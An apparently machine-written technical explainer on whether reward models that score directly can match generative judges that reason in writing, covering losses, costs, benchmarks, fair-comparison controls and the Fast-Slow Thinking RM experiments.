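# Whether a reward model that writes no rationale can match a generative judge that reasons

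## Scoring heads, generative judges and the cost of a written rationale

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the output of another model. Developers of large language models rely on these ratings because people cannot read and grade every response a model writes during training. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and a language model (the policy) is trained to write responses that score well. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two other uses, which are choosing the best of several candidate answers once a model is in service and filtering machine-written data for later training. In all of these uses the rating replaces a person's judgment, so its errors affect whatever the developer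 trains or selects.

Most reward models are built from ordinary language models, but they differ in how they produce a verdict. A discriminative reward model takes a prompt and a response and immediately returns a score. A generative judge first writes an assessment, called a rationale, and then gives a score or names the better response. Writing the rationale often makes the verdict more accurate but always makes it slower, so researchers have tried to train discriminative models to reproduce the verdicts of generative judges.

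### The scalar head and the Bradley–Terry loss

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. A final layer normally converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. The classic reward model replaces this final layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head, so it can no longer write text. The scalar head multiplies the last token's hidden state $h$ by a list of learned weights $w$ and returns a single number, $r = w \cdot h$.

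The training data seldom say what that number should be. They contain comparisons: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of a preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the weights of the head and of the language model beneath it to make the observed preferences probable, which means minimising the loss

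$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose the prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. The preferred response gives 100 °C in four words, and the rejected one gives 90 °C in a confident paragraph. Early in training, the head might score the correct response 0.4 and the wrong one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model assigns the human choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The update pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Later, the scores might be 1.5 and −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.88, a loss of 0.13 and an update strength of 0.12. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has little further influence. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.5 and 99.5 would give the same loss, and a score of 1.5 has no meaning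 by itself.

The label in this example carries one bit of information. It records which response won but not why, so the model can lower its loss by using any feature of the text that predicts the winner. If correct answers in the training set also tend to be short, the model will learn to rely partly on brevity where it should rely on knowledge of boiling points.

### The generative judge

A generative judge keeps the layer that produces words, and the developer prompts it with instructions, the user's request and one or more responses. The prompt in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to judge two assistants' answers impartially, considering factors such as relevance, accuracy and depth. In slow mode, the model then compares the answers step by step and ends with "A" or "B".

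*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes rationales with intermediate results that later parts of the text can use. In one, the judge compares two recipes for tahu gejrot, an Indonesian tofu dish. It first favours recipe B because recipe A breaks off before the end. It starts to reconsider after checking the sauces, because A includes kecap manis, a sweet soy sauce that belongs in the dish, while B lists plain soy sauce. In another, the judge solves a geometry problem itself, gets 315, and rejects the response that answered 363.

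Training such a judge needs only a small change to ordinary language-model training. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R2*, write the loss as the sum of two terms, where $s$ is the full input, $z$ the rationale and $l$ the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(z \mid s) - \log \pi(l \mid s, z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. Without $z$, the loss is $-\log \pi(l \mid s)$, which applies to a model that names the winner with no explanation. Both models are generative because they produce the verdict as a token, but only the model that uses $z$ writes out its reasoning.

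Whatever its architecture, a reward model can judge in one of two formats. A pointwise model rates one response by itself, while a pairwise model compares two. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, gives the examples "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" and "Response 1 is better than Response 2". A scalar head trains on pairs but judges pointwise, so it is easy to mistake for a pairwise model. Pairwise judging lets the model compare the answers directly, but standard reinforcement learning algorithms take a number for each response. The order in which the two responses appear can also sway the verdict, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders.

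Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a generative judge, unlike a scalar head, can benefit from repeated calls. It can sample several rationales for the same response and add up or vote on the verdicts, which often improves them. A scalar head returns the same number every time.

### Scores read from token probabilities

A judge that ends with a printed score throws information away. Before the model settles on a token it has a probability for every candidate, and these probabilities yield a finer score than the token does. If $q(s)$ is the probability of score token $s$, the expected score is

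$$\mu = \sum_s s \, q(s)$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model might assign one response probabilities of 0.3 on "3", 0.6 on "4" and 0.1 on "5", which gives an expected score of 3.8. For another response, it might assign 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the same tokens, which gives 4.2. The most likely token is "4" in both cases. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Z-Reward* that a policy that receives the printed score gets the same reward for both responses, so the reward does not favor the better one. The method also works with words, since the probability of "Yes" after the question "Is the answer correct?" can serve as a score.

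A generative judge doesn't need to write a rationale. If the prompt asks for the verdict straight away, a single forward pass produces the probabilities at the first output position. Wu and colleagues build the fast mode of their model this way and train it with a Bradley–Terry loss on the probabilities of "A" and "B".

The question of whether a fast scorer can match a reasoning judge is also not limited to scorers with a linear head. The layer that produces words computes a raw value for each token by multiplying the hidden state $h$ by that token's weights, so the log-odds of "A" over "B" are $(w_A - w_B) \cdot h$. This is the scalar head's formula, with $w_A - w_B$ as the weights. An expected score combines a handful of such products. In every case the model computes its verdict in one forward pass, and the readout adds almost no computation. A pairwise first-token verdict uses both responses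 while a pointwise head sees only one, but that is a difference in the input. The term "direct scorer" therefore covers any reward model that gives its verdict in one forward pass without generating reasoning, whatever its last layer.

### Between no text and full text

Some designs generate something before the verdict without being full generative judges. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, replace the written rationale with a series of continuous vectors, each a blend of the model's own token representations, which the model feeds back to itself in place of words. On four test sets, their judge took 64 to 79 of these steps on average, where a comparable judge wrote 582 to 721 tokens. Although it produces no readable text, the design does not count as a direct scorer, because each step still needs its own forward pass and builds on the ones before it.

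*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, August 2024) is closer to the full-text end. Ankner, Paul and colleagues objected that a scalar head wastes the language model's ability to write and forces all reasoning to happen implicitly, inside one forward pass. At the time, language models prompted to act as judges generally did worse than scalar heads at picking the preferred response, so this was not an obvious fault. Their model writes a critique of a single response, and a scalar head then scores the response from the prompt, the response and the critique.

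To train it, they fine-tuned Llama-3 models on critiques from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, had the fine-tuned models write their own critiques of the same responses, and trained the head on those. Heads trained on the larger model's critiques did clearly worse, because the critiques they were given in use differed from the ones in their training data.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, the critiques raised average accuracy over a plain scalar head by 4.65 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for the 70-billion one. When the reward model had to pick the best of 16 responses, the win rate of its picks rose less, by 1.84 and 0.89 points. The comparison does not quite isolate the effect of writing, because the critique models had also trained on explanations from a 405-billion-parameter model, while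 the plain heads trained only on preference labels. Some of the improvement may have come from this richer training data, and a scorer that writes nothing might be able to gain that part too. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same layout of critique and head but trains the critique to make the head more accurate.

| Design | Generated before the verdict | Direct scorer? |
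|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | Nothing | Yes |
| First-token verdict ("A" or "B", "Yes" or "No") | Nothing | Yes |
| Expected score at the first output position | Nothing | Yes |
| Latent steps | Dozens of continuous vectors | No |
| Scalar head that reads a critique | A written critique | No |
| Expected score after a rationale | A written rationale | No |
| Generative judge with a printed verdict | A written rationale | No |

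### What a rationale costs

Jin and colleagues measured about 750 output tokens per judgement for models that reason and one for a direct scorer. Rationales on hard problems can take thousands of tokens, so 750 to 1,000 is a moderate assumption.

The amount of arithmetic differs less than these figures suggest. Processing a token takes about the same number of operations whether the model is reading it or writing it, so adding a 750-token rationale to a 1,000-token prompt increases the work by about 75%. But the model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel in one forward pass, while it must write a rationale one token at a time, with a new pass for each. Wu and colleagues timed both modes of their 8-billion-parameter model. The direct verdict took 0.117 seconds and the reasoned one took 27 seconds, about 230 times as long.

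Reinforcement learning multiplies the difference. A training step might have 512 prompts and 8 responses to each, or 4,096 responses in all. A direct scorer would need 4,096 forward passes. A pointwise judge that writes 750 to 1,000 tokens per response would generate 3.1 to 4.1 million tokens per step, or three to four billion over 1,000 steps. Pairwise judging requires even more tokens. Hong and colleagues compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, and 8 responses form 28 pairs, so the step would need 14,336 judgements and 10.8 to 14.3 million tokens. Judging each pair in both orders would double those numbers.

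With a direct scorer, rating takes up little of the total compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the reward model's single pass as needing considerably less compute than the policy's token-by-token generation. A generative judge also generates text token by token, and in the pairwise example it writes three and a half rationales for every response the policy produces.

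A busy server can generate many rationales at once, so scoring times measured in training differ by less than the factor of 230 for a single judgement. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two matched training runs. Scoring took a total of 8,046 seconds with a probe (a small readout attached to a language model) on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 84,662 seconds, or 10.5 times as long, with an 8-billion-parameter generative judge. Part of that gap comes from the difference in model size. The totals also add together calls that can run at the same time, so they can exceed the elapsed time.

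Apart from speed, a direct score has the advantage of being differentiable, which a printed verdict is not. This matters for image generators because the generator turns a prompt into pixels and the reward model turns the pixels into a score, so the derivatives of the score show how to adjust each of the generator's weights to raise it. Jin and colleagues train an image generator this way. A written rationale breaks this chain of derivatives because picking a word is a discrete choice with no derivative. One can hold the rationale fixed and differentiate only the score probabilities that follow it, but the result ignores how a different image would have changed the rationale. Language-model policies gain little from a differentiable score, since their responses consist of discrete tokens anyway and reinforcement learning needs only the score's value.

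### The question

Internalising a judge's reasoning means training a model to give the verdicts the reasoning would have produced, without writing the reasoning out. The question is how closely a direct scorer can be trained to match the verdicts a generative judge reaches through semantic reasoning in a written rationale, and whether the match holds on unfamiliar material and against a policy being trained to raise the score.

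Semantic reasoning means judging a response by its content. The judge checks whether the facts are right, whether each step of an argument follows from the last, whether the response obeys the constraints in the prompt, and whether it means what the user needed it to mean. A response can pass one of these checks and fail another, as in Yuan and colleagues' example of a response that is factually correct but breaks an explicit instruction.

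Reacting to surface features such as length or format can produce correct verdicts for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues describe a known flaw in RewardBench that allows this. In its mathematics problems, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a typeset box, while the rejected answer puts it after the heading "# Answer". A direct scorer that had learned to look for the box would agree with a careful judge on those problems without checking the mathematics. RM-Bench, a later benchmark, tests for this weakness with responses that differ subtly in content and with changes of length and formatting that should not affect the verdict.

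## What would count as matching a judge that reasons

A direct scorer could match a generative judge in four senses. It could have the same average accuracy on a benchmark, give the same verdict on every item, be as accurate as the judge on material unlike its training data, or be equally useful as a reward, meaning that a policy trained against either one ends up equally good. Matching in one sense does not guarantee matching in the next. Most papers report average accuracy because it is the easiest to measure, but a developer who wants to replace a slow judge in reinforcement learning needs the scorer to be equally useful as a reward.

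### Accuracy, agreement and usefulness

A scorer and a judge can disagree far more often than the difference in their accuracy suggests. Suppose each picks the better response in 88% of pairs, so each is wrong on 12%. They never disagree if they are wrong on the same pairs, but they disagree on about 21% of pairs if their errors are statistically independent, and on 24% if their errors do not overlap. When Wu and colleagues ran the fast and slow modes of their 8-billion-parameter model on JudgeBench, a test of objective correctness, the slow mode was about 7 points more accurate, but the two modes gave opposite verdicts on 44% of the items.

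Full agreement with the judge is not quite the right target either. A reward model that copies every verdict also copies the judge's mistakes, and on 18% of the JudgeBench items the fast mode was right and the slow mode wrong. A judge that samples its rationales can also give different verdicts on the same item. If it reaches its usual verdict on an item 90% of the time, two of its runs agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a reward model that always gives the usual verdict agrees with a run 90% of the time. A reward model's agreement with the judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs of the judge agree.

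Agreement on a benchmark can also rest on a surface feature, such as RewardBench's typeset boxes, and then it will not carry over to other material. Average accuracy is also an unreliable guide to performance on other tasks. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model with a scalar head, averages 85.6 on three common benchmarks, slightly above the 83.9 of Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The order reverses on IF-RewardBench, which asks for a ranking of responses by how well they follow instructions. The scalar model's rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.133 with the correct ones (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.411 for the judge. Reasoning cannot fully explain the gap, because two older generative reward models with 32 billion parameters scored even lower than the scalar model, at 0.072 and 0.052.

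A reward model that matches the judge's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs may still be less useful for training, because the policy's responses can drift away from those in a fixed test set. For example, a scorer might agree with the judge on 99% of unfamiliar test responses but overrate the 1% that contain invented citations. A policy trained with this scorer would write more and more invented citations because they raise its score, until the flaw affected much of its output.

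*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. When 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, the quality of their picks correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87. The scores predicted much less when 17 reward models were used to train policies with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers produced much worse ones, and the strongest factor was whether the reward model and the policy started from different models. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top models and the results of training against them.

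Pair accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between two scores. Malik and colleagues cite work showing that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses affects training, so two reward models that rank responses identically can still have different effects when used to train a policy.

### The share of the gap recovered

Average accuracy remains the usual starting point, and a ratio makes it easier to interpret. Let $A_{\text{direct}}$ be the accuracy of an ordinary direct scorer, $A_{\text{judge}}$ that of the generative judge, and $A_{\text{student}}$ that of a direct scorer trained to imitate a judge. The share of the gap recovered is

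$$R = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{direct}}}{A_{\text{judge}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

A student no better than the baseline gets 0, and one as accurate as the judge gets 1. The result depends heavily on which judge is used in the denominator. In the invented figures below, the direct baseline scores 80 and the student 86 in every row.

| Comparator | Judge's accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
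| Judge of the student's own size, one rationale | 87 | 6/7 = 86% |
| The same judge, voting over 32 rationales | 89 | 6/9 = 67% |
| A much larger teacher, one rationale | 92 | 6/12 = 50% |

The same student may have recovered nearly all of the gap or half of it, depending on which judge it is compared with. Comparison with a judge of the student's own size shows how much the student loses by not writing. Comparison with the voting judge shows how close the student comes to what a developer could get from the same model by using more compute on each verdict. The larger teacher also knows more than the student, so part of the gap between them would remain even if the student could reason in writing.

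Extra knowledge can also inflate the student's result. If a large teacher's verdicts taught the student facts that its base model lacked, the student might score 88 and recover 114% of the gap to the judge of its own size without having internalised any reasoning. A weak baseline can do the same. If poor tuning had left the direct scorer at 76, the student in the first row would have recovered 91% of the gap.

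The share of the gap recovered is unstable when the gap is small. *FastGuide* (2026) uses a version of JudgeBench with 270 prompts. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on 270 items is about 2.8 points, and a 3-point gap is about eight items. A few verdicts that are correct by chance could raise the share recovered from a third to the whole gap.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Published score tables can mislead on this question. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025) compared scalar and reasoning reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark built to resist judging by style. Its best reasoning model scored 85.9 and the best scalar model 70.9, and it concluded that scalar models plateau on reasoning tasks. But the scalar model was built on Llama 3.1 and the reasoning model on Qwen3, with different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The table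 also left out Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar models released that summer. *Skill-RM* lists one of them, with only 8 billion parameters, at 92.8, which is higher than the reasoning model's score.

A fair comparison must first use the same base model for both, since a reward model inherits much of what its base model knows. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models, which write no rationale, on various base models, and those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models at mathematics. Comparisons with a shared base still favour generative judges. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues collect nine such comparisons from two studies, and in all nine the generative model led to more correct final answers, by 2.4 to 9 points.

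The training prompts, the labels and the amount of data need to be the same too. Malik and colleagues found that one preference dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, and another with factual accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, and they say Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 20 million annotations. The Skywork model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base scores 73.4 on JudgeBench, one point above Wu and colleagues' slow mode and eight above their fast mode. With a thousandfold difference in data, that result cannot show whether the direct scorer needed any reasoning from a judge.

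The scalar model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) scores each response separately, whereas many generative judges see two responses side by side, which may give them an advantage. A fair test uses the same input format for both models, either by giving the direct scorer both responses or by having the judge rate them one at a time. Evaluators also need to give each model the same number of chances. Malik and colleagues ran generative models in two formats, picking the best response and rating each separately, and reported the better result.

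A less obvious control is a second student trained on verdicts that the teacher gives without reasoning. The experimenter collects two sets of verdicts from one teacher on the same prompts, one given immediately and one given after a rationale, then trains two copies of the same base model, one on each set. This control is needed because distillation can help for reasons unrelated to rationales. The teacher may be more capable than the student, its probabilities carry more information than a bare label, and it can label prompts that no person has judged. Both students get these benefits, so only the difference between their results can come from the teacher's reasoning.

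Part of that difference may still come from label quality, because a teacher that reasons makes fewer mistakes. Where correct answers are known, a third student can train on them directly. If it does as well as the reasoning judge's student, the rationales helped only by making the labels more accurate.

The design of the scoring head also affects a reward model's performance. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) kept the base model and training corpus of an existing scalar model but replaced its head with a small network that turns random noise into scores over ten steps. The average over several benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 66.2, although the new model wrote no rationale. If a study gives its student a better head than its baseline has, researchers could mistake such a gain for internalised reasoning.

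Finally, the same researchers should run every model under the same procedure, because published scores for a single model can differ by about as much as the gap a distillation study tries to close. For INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model, Jiao and colleagues report an RM-Bench score of 70.9, Wu and colleagues report 73.8 in their main table, and *Skill-RM* reports 75.4. For DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative judge, published JudgeBench scores range from 63.0 to 69.0.

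### The benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the oldest of the common tests. Its pairs of responses cover chat, reasoning and safety. Some items pair working code with buggy code, and others check whether a model refuses the right requests. Step-by-step checking is most useful on the mathematics and code items. Top models now score around 95%, which leaves little room to see a gap between reward models that write no rationale and judges that reason. In some of the mathematics pairs, the typeset boxes around answers also reveal which response is correct.

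RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. It usually offers one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on most of the test. Its six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. A ties item has several right answers, as when the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and the model should rate all of them above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer to another. An instruction-following item might add "Answer without the letter u". A program can verify that, whereas a reader has to check the response word by word.

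The averages on this benchmark don't show the models' opposite strengths. In the scores that Malik and colleagues published, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 84.1 to 79.5 overall and by 98.4 to 80.5 in focus, but Gemini leads by 89.8 to 77.6 in mathematics. The factuality labels are weaker than the others because they depend on agreement between two language models, with only spot checks by people, so a direct scorer could lose points there for a correct judgment.

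RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) counts 529 in mathematics, 228 in code, 441 in safety and 129 in chat. Unit tests determine which code responses are correct, and mathematics responses are checked against known answers. For chat, the benchmark's makers created wrong responses by inserting factual errors into good ones from GPT-4o. Right and wrong responses each come in three styles, from brief to long and heavily formatted, which gives a three-by-three grid of pairs. The easy, normal and hard scores come from different parts of this grid, and the hard score uses pairs in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

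Direct scoring can do well on the hard part of RM-Bench. The fast mode of Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, which writes no rationale, gets 79.4 on the easy part and 81.5 on the hard part. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scores 95.1 on RewardBench, gets 91.8 on the easy part but only 44.8 on the hard part, which is worse than guessing. The hard part therefore measures resistance to style more than reasoning. The need for reasoning depends on the subject. A rationale raised the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' model from 75.7 to 89.4 in mathematics and from 64.9 to 75.8 in code, but by little more than a point in chat and safety.

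JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both responses in a pair come from the same model and only one is objectively correct, so a scorer cannot do well just by recognising which model is better. The effect of a rationale varies, even though most items look as if they should reward careful checking. With a rationale, the score of Wu and colleagues' model rose from 58.6 to 77.6 on the reasoning items but fell from 62.6 to 61.9 on the knowledge items, perhaps because writing a rationale cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. The benchmark's main weakness is its small size.

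PPE Correctness is half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a collection of 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. The Correctness half takes questions with checkable answers from five existing tests, which cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, code and instruction following. A reward model has to rate correct responses above incorrect ones, or pick a correct one from a large pool. Working out the answer could help a judge on nearly every item. Malik and colleagues warn that reusing prompts from widely used tests risks contamination, meaning that models may have already seen the prompts in training.

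The next table gives the highest scores for each type of model in the 2026 comparisons from Wu and colleagues, *Skill-RM*, and Wang and colleagues. It excludes runs in which the judge received extra material for each item, such as a reference answer or a list of constraints. With such material, generative judges in *Skill-RM* reach 86.0 on RewardBench 2 and 93.1 on JudgeBench.

| Benchmark | Best direct scorer | Best generative judge |
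|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 (INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B) | 93.9 (EvalPlanner-Llama-3.1-70B) |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | 85.0 (Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B) |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | 91.5 (Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B) |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | 86.2 (o3-mini, high effort) |
| PPE Correctness | 75.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | 69.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

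Direct scorers lead in three of the five rows, but none meets the conditions of a fair test. Skill-RM gives its judge a written evaluation procedure and lets it run checks. Without the procedure and checks, Qwen3.5-27B scores 81.1 on RewardBench 2 and 89.8 on RM-Bench. The generative models in the PPE comparison are mostly from 2024, so the direct scorer's lead there may be due to its newer base model and larger training set.

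### Items that only a rationale gets right

A benchmark average includes many items that any competent scorer gets right immediately, and these don't show whether a student has internalised reasoning. The most informative test set contains only the items that a judge gets right with a rationale and wrong without one. Wu and colleagues found that such cases made up 25.7% of their 8-billion-parameter model's decisions on JudgeBench (180 of 700) and 12.0% on RM-Bench (952 of 7,962).

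Some of these cases are luck. A model that guesses in both modes will be right only with the rationale a quarter of the time and right only without it equally often, so the number of opposite cases gives a rough idea of how much luck is involved. There were 127 on JudgeBench and 331 on RM-Bench. If all of them came from guessing, a similar number in the telling set did too, which leaves about 53 JudgeBench decisions and 621 RM-Bench decisions where the rationale made the difference. The true numbers are probably higher, because Wu and colleagues attribute many of the opposite cases to overthinking. Still, luck accounts for a much smaller share of the telling set on RM-Bench than on JudgeBench.

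An experimenter can further reduce the effect of luck by sampling several rationales for each pair, with the responses in both orders, and keeping only the pairs that the judge nearly always gets right and the direct baseline consistently gets wrong. Even then, a correct verdict may rest on a faulty rationale.

The experimenter should also compare the student's score on this set with that of a second direct baseline, trained in the same way as the first but from a different random start. The first baseline defined the set and scores zero on it, so almost any other scorer will look like an improvement. If the second baseline gets 30% of the items right and the student 50%, training on the judge's verdicts accounts for 20 points of the student's score. The experimenter should also score the student and the second baseline on the opposite set, where the direct verdict was right and the judge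 was wrong, because a student that has learned the judge's mistakes will lose points there.

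## The same model judging at once and after reasoning

The simplest way to keep the base model the same is to let one model judge the same responses twice, once immediately and once after reasoning.

By 2024, researchers were comparing judges that reason with judges that do not. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used the probability of a verdict token as a reward, and in *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues took a similar approach. *Flex-Judge* (2025), a paper on multimodal judges, describes both approaches as significantly better than judges that do not reason. Many newer models can answer with or without reasoning, which makes it easier to compare the two with everything else held fixed.

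### Two modes in one model

The most detailed comparison comes from Fast-Slow Thinking RM, which Wu and colleagues built on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The model is prompted to begin its response with "A", "B" or "tie". The fast verdict is whichever of "A" and "B" is more probable at the first output position. To start slow mode, the system appends "tie" to the prompt, as if the model had already output it, and the model then reasons before it answers.

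Training has two stages, and the first covers only the fast verdict. If $z^*$ is the correct label, $\bar z$ the wrong one and $\pi$ the model's probability for a token at the first position, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\pi(z^*) - \pi(\bar z)\big) - \log\big(\pi(A) + \pi(B)\big)$$

The first term falls as the model shifts probability to the correct label. The second penalises any probability given to words other than the two labels. If the model gives 0.7 to the correct label and 0.2 to the wrong one, the two terms are 0.47 and 0.11.

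The usual Bradley–Terry loss subtracts scores that can grow without limit, while this version subtracts two probabilities, which can differ by at most 1. This weakens its response to confident mistakes. When the model gives 99% of the probability to the wrong label, this version corrects the token logits only about 1/70 as strongly as the usual loss would. The fast mode may therefore keep some errors that a standard scalar head would unlearn.

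The second stage trains the slow mode by reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of eight rationales for each pair. A rationale scores 1 if it ends in the correct verdict, 0 if it ends in the wrong one and −1 if it breaks the required format. Each update raises the probability of rationales that scored above their group's average. The model gets no example rationales, so it has to learn useful ways of reasoning on its own.

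The table shows accuracy after both stages and, for comparison, after one stage alone.

| Model and benchmark | Fast | Slow | Fast, first stage only | Slow, second stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| 8B, RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 83.4 |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| 4B, RewardBench | 85.9 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 89.8 |
| 4B, RM-Bench | 77.7 | 84.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
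| 4B, JudgeBench | 67.0 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 55.1 |

With both stages, reasoning adds 4 to 8 points for the 8B model and 2 to 7 for the 4B model. Reasoning helps more than doubling the model's size, since the 4B model in slow mode beats the 8B model in fast mode on all three benchmarks.

### How much of the gap comes from training

Wu and colleagues did not train the two modes equally, since the slow mode benefits from both stages and the fast mode gets almost nothing from the second. When each mode has only its own stage, the 8B model's gap between modes disappears on RewardBench, falls from 7.9 points to 3.3 on RM-Bench, and barely changes on JudgeBench, at 6.3 points. This comparison is also flawed, because the slow mode can be unstable without the first stage. The 4B version scored 55.1 on JudgeBench because it often failed to reach a definite verdict. The experiment also lacks a fast model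 with a second stage of direct training, which would show whether more training alone could narrow the gap.

The second stage taught the model to reach better verdicts by reasoning, but the scores for immediate verdicts in the table changed by no more than 0.7 points. The improvement did not carry over by itself, even though both modes use the same weights. A developer who wants the model to internalise its reasoning, so that its immediate verdicts improve too, probably has to train for that.

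In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) used the same data to train one set of models by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing the better response, and another set, called DirectJudge, to choose immediately. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 82.2 to DirectJudge's 80.2 at 7 billion parameters, and 91.2 to 90.4 at 32 billion. These gaps are less than half those Wu and colleagues found on the same benchmark. With voting over 16 rationales, the reasoning judge's lead grows to 4.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.5 at 32 billion.

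Even this comparison is not entirely fair. Training the reasoning judge took more computation because it had to write whole rationales. Both judges started from models that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, which may have put DirectJudge at a disadvantage.

Another way to treat the modes equally is to train neither. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen3 models to judge each RewardBench pair in both orders, with reasoning switched on or off. Averaged over the benchmark's four categories, the 4B model scored 79.1 without reasoning and 89.7 with it.

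Wu and colleagues started from the same 4B model, and their averages over the same categories are 85.6 in fast mode and 89.2 in slow mode. The comparison is rough because the prompts and procedures differ, but it suggests that training raised the average for direct verdicts by more than six points without raising the average for reasoned ones. If so, training on ordinary preference labels closed about 60% of the original gap between direct and reasoned verdicts without any rationales from a teacher. A distillation study therefore needs a trained direct judge as its baseline.

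### How many verdicts can skip the rationale

A judge could save time by reasoning only about the pairs that need it. Wu and colleagues' hybrid always runs the fast mode first and then uses two measures of confidence to decide whether to continue:

$$C_I = |\pi(A) - \pi(B)|, \qquad C_T = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{x} \log \pi(x)$$

$C_I$ is the margin between the probabilities of the two labels. The sum in $C_T$ runs over the 20 most likely tokens other than "A" and "B", so $C_T$ is low when the model gives noticeable probability to irrelevant words. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training pairs that the fast mode judged correctly. For the 8B model, the margin threshold is 0.642, or roughly 82% for one label and 18% for the other. The threshold for $C_T$ is 15.1, or a typical probability of about one in four million for each irrelevant token.

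The paper's formula has the model reason only when both measures are below their thresholds, but the results fit a rule that triggers reasoning when either one is. A rule that required both to be low would trigger reasoning less often than either measure alone, so it would save more tokens. On RewardBench, the two measures together saved 39.1% of the tokens that full reasoning would use, less than the margin alone (57.7%) or $C_T$ alone (42.9%).

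The 8B hybrid kept nearly all of the slow mode's accuracy, but its savings varied greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Verdicts given at once | Tokens saved | Hybrid accuracy | Slow accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 46.4% | 39.1% | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench | 35.9% | 22.3% | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| JudgeBench | 8.4% | 6.2% | 73.0 | 72.4 |

The 4B hybrid saved 31.2%, 19.9% and 6.5% of tokens. Token savings are lower than the share of immediate verdicts because the pairs the model judges without reasoning tend to be ones that would have had shorter rationales.

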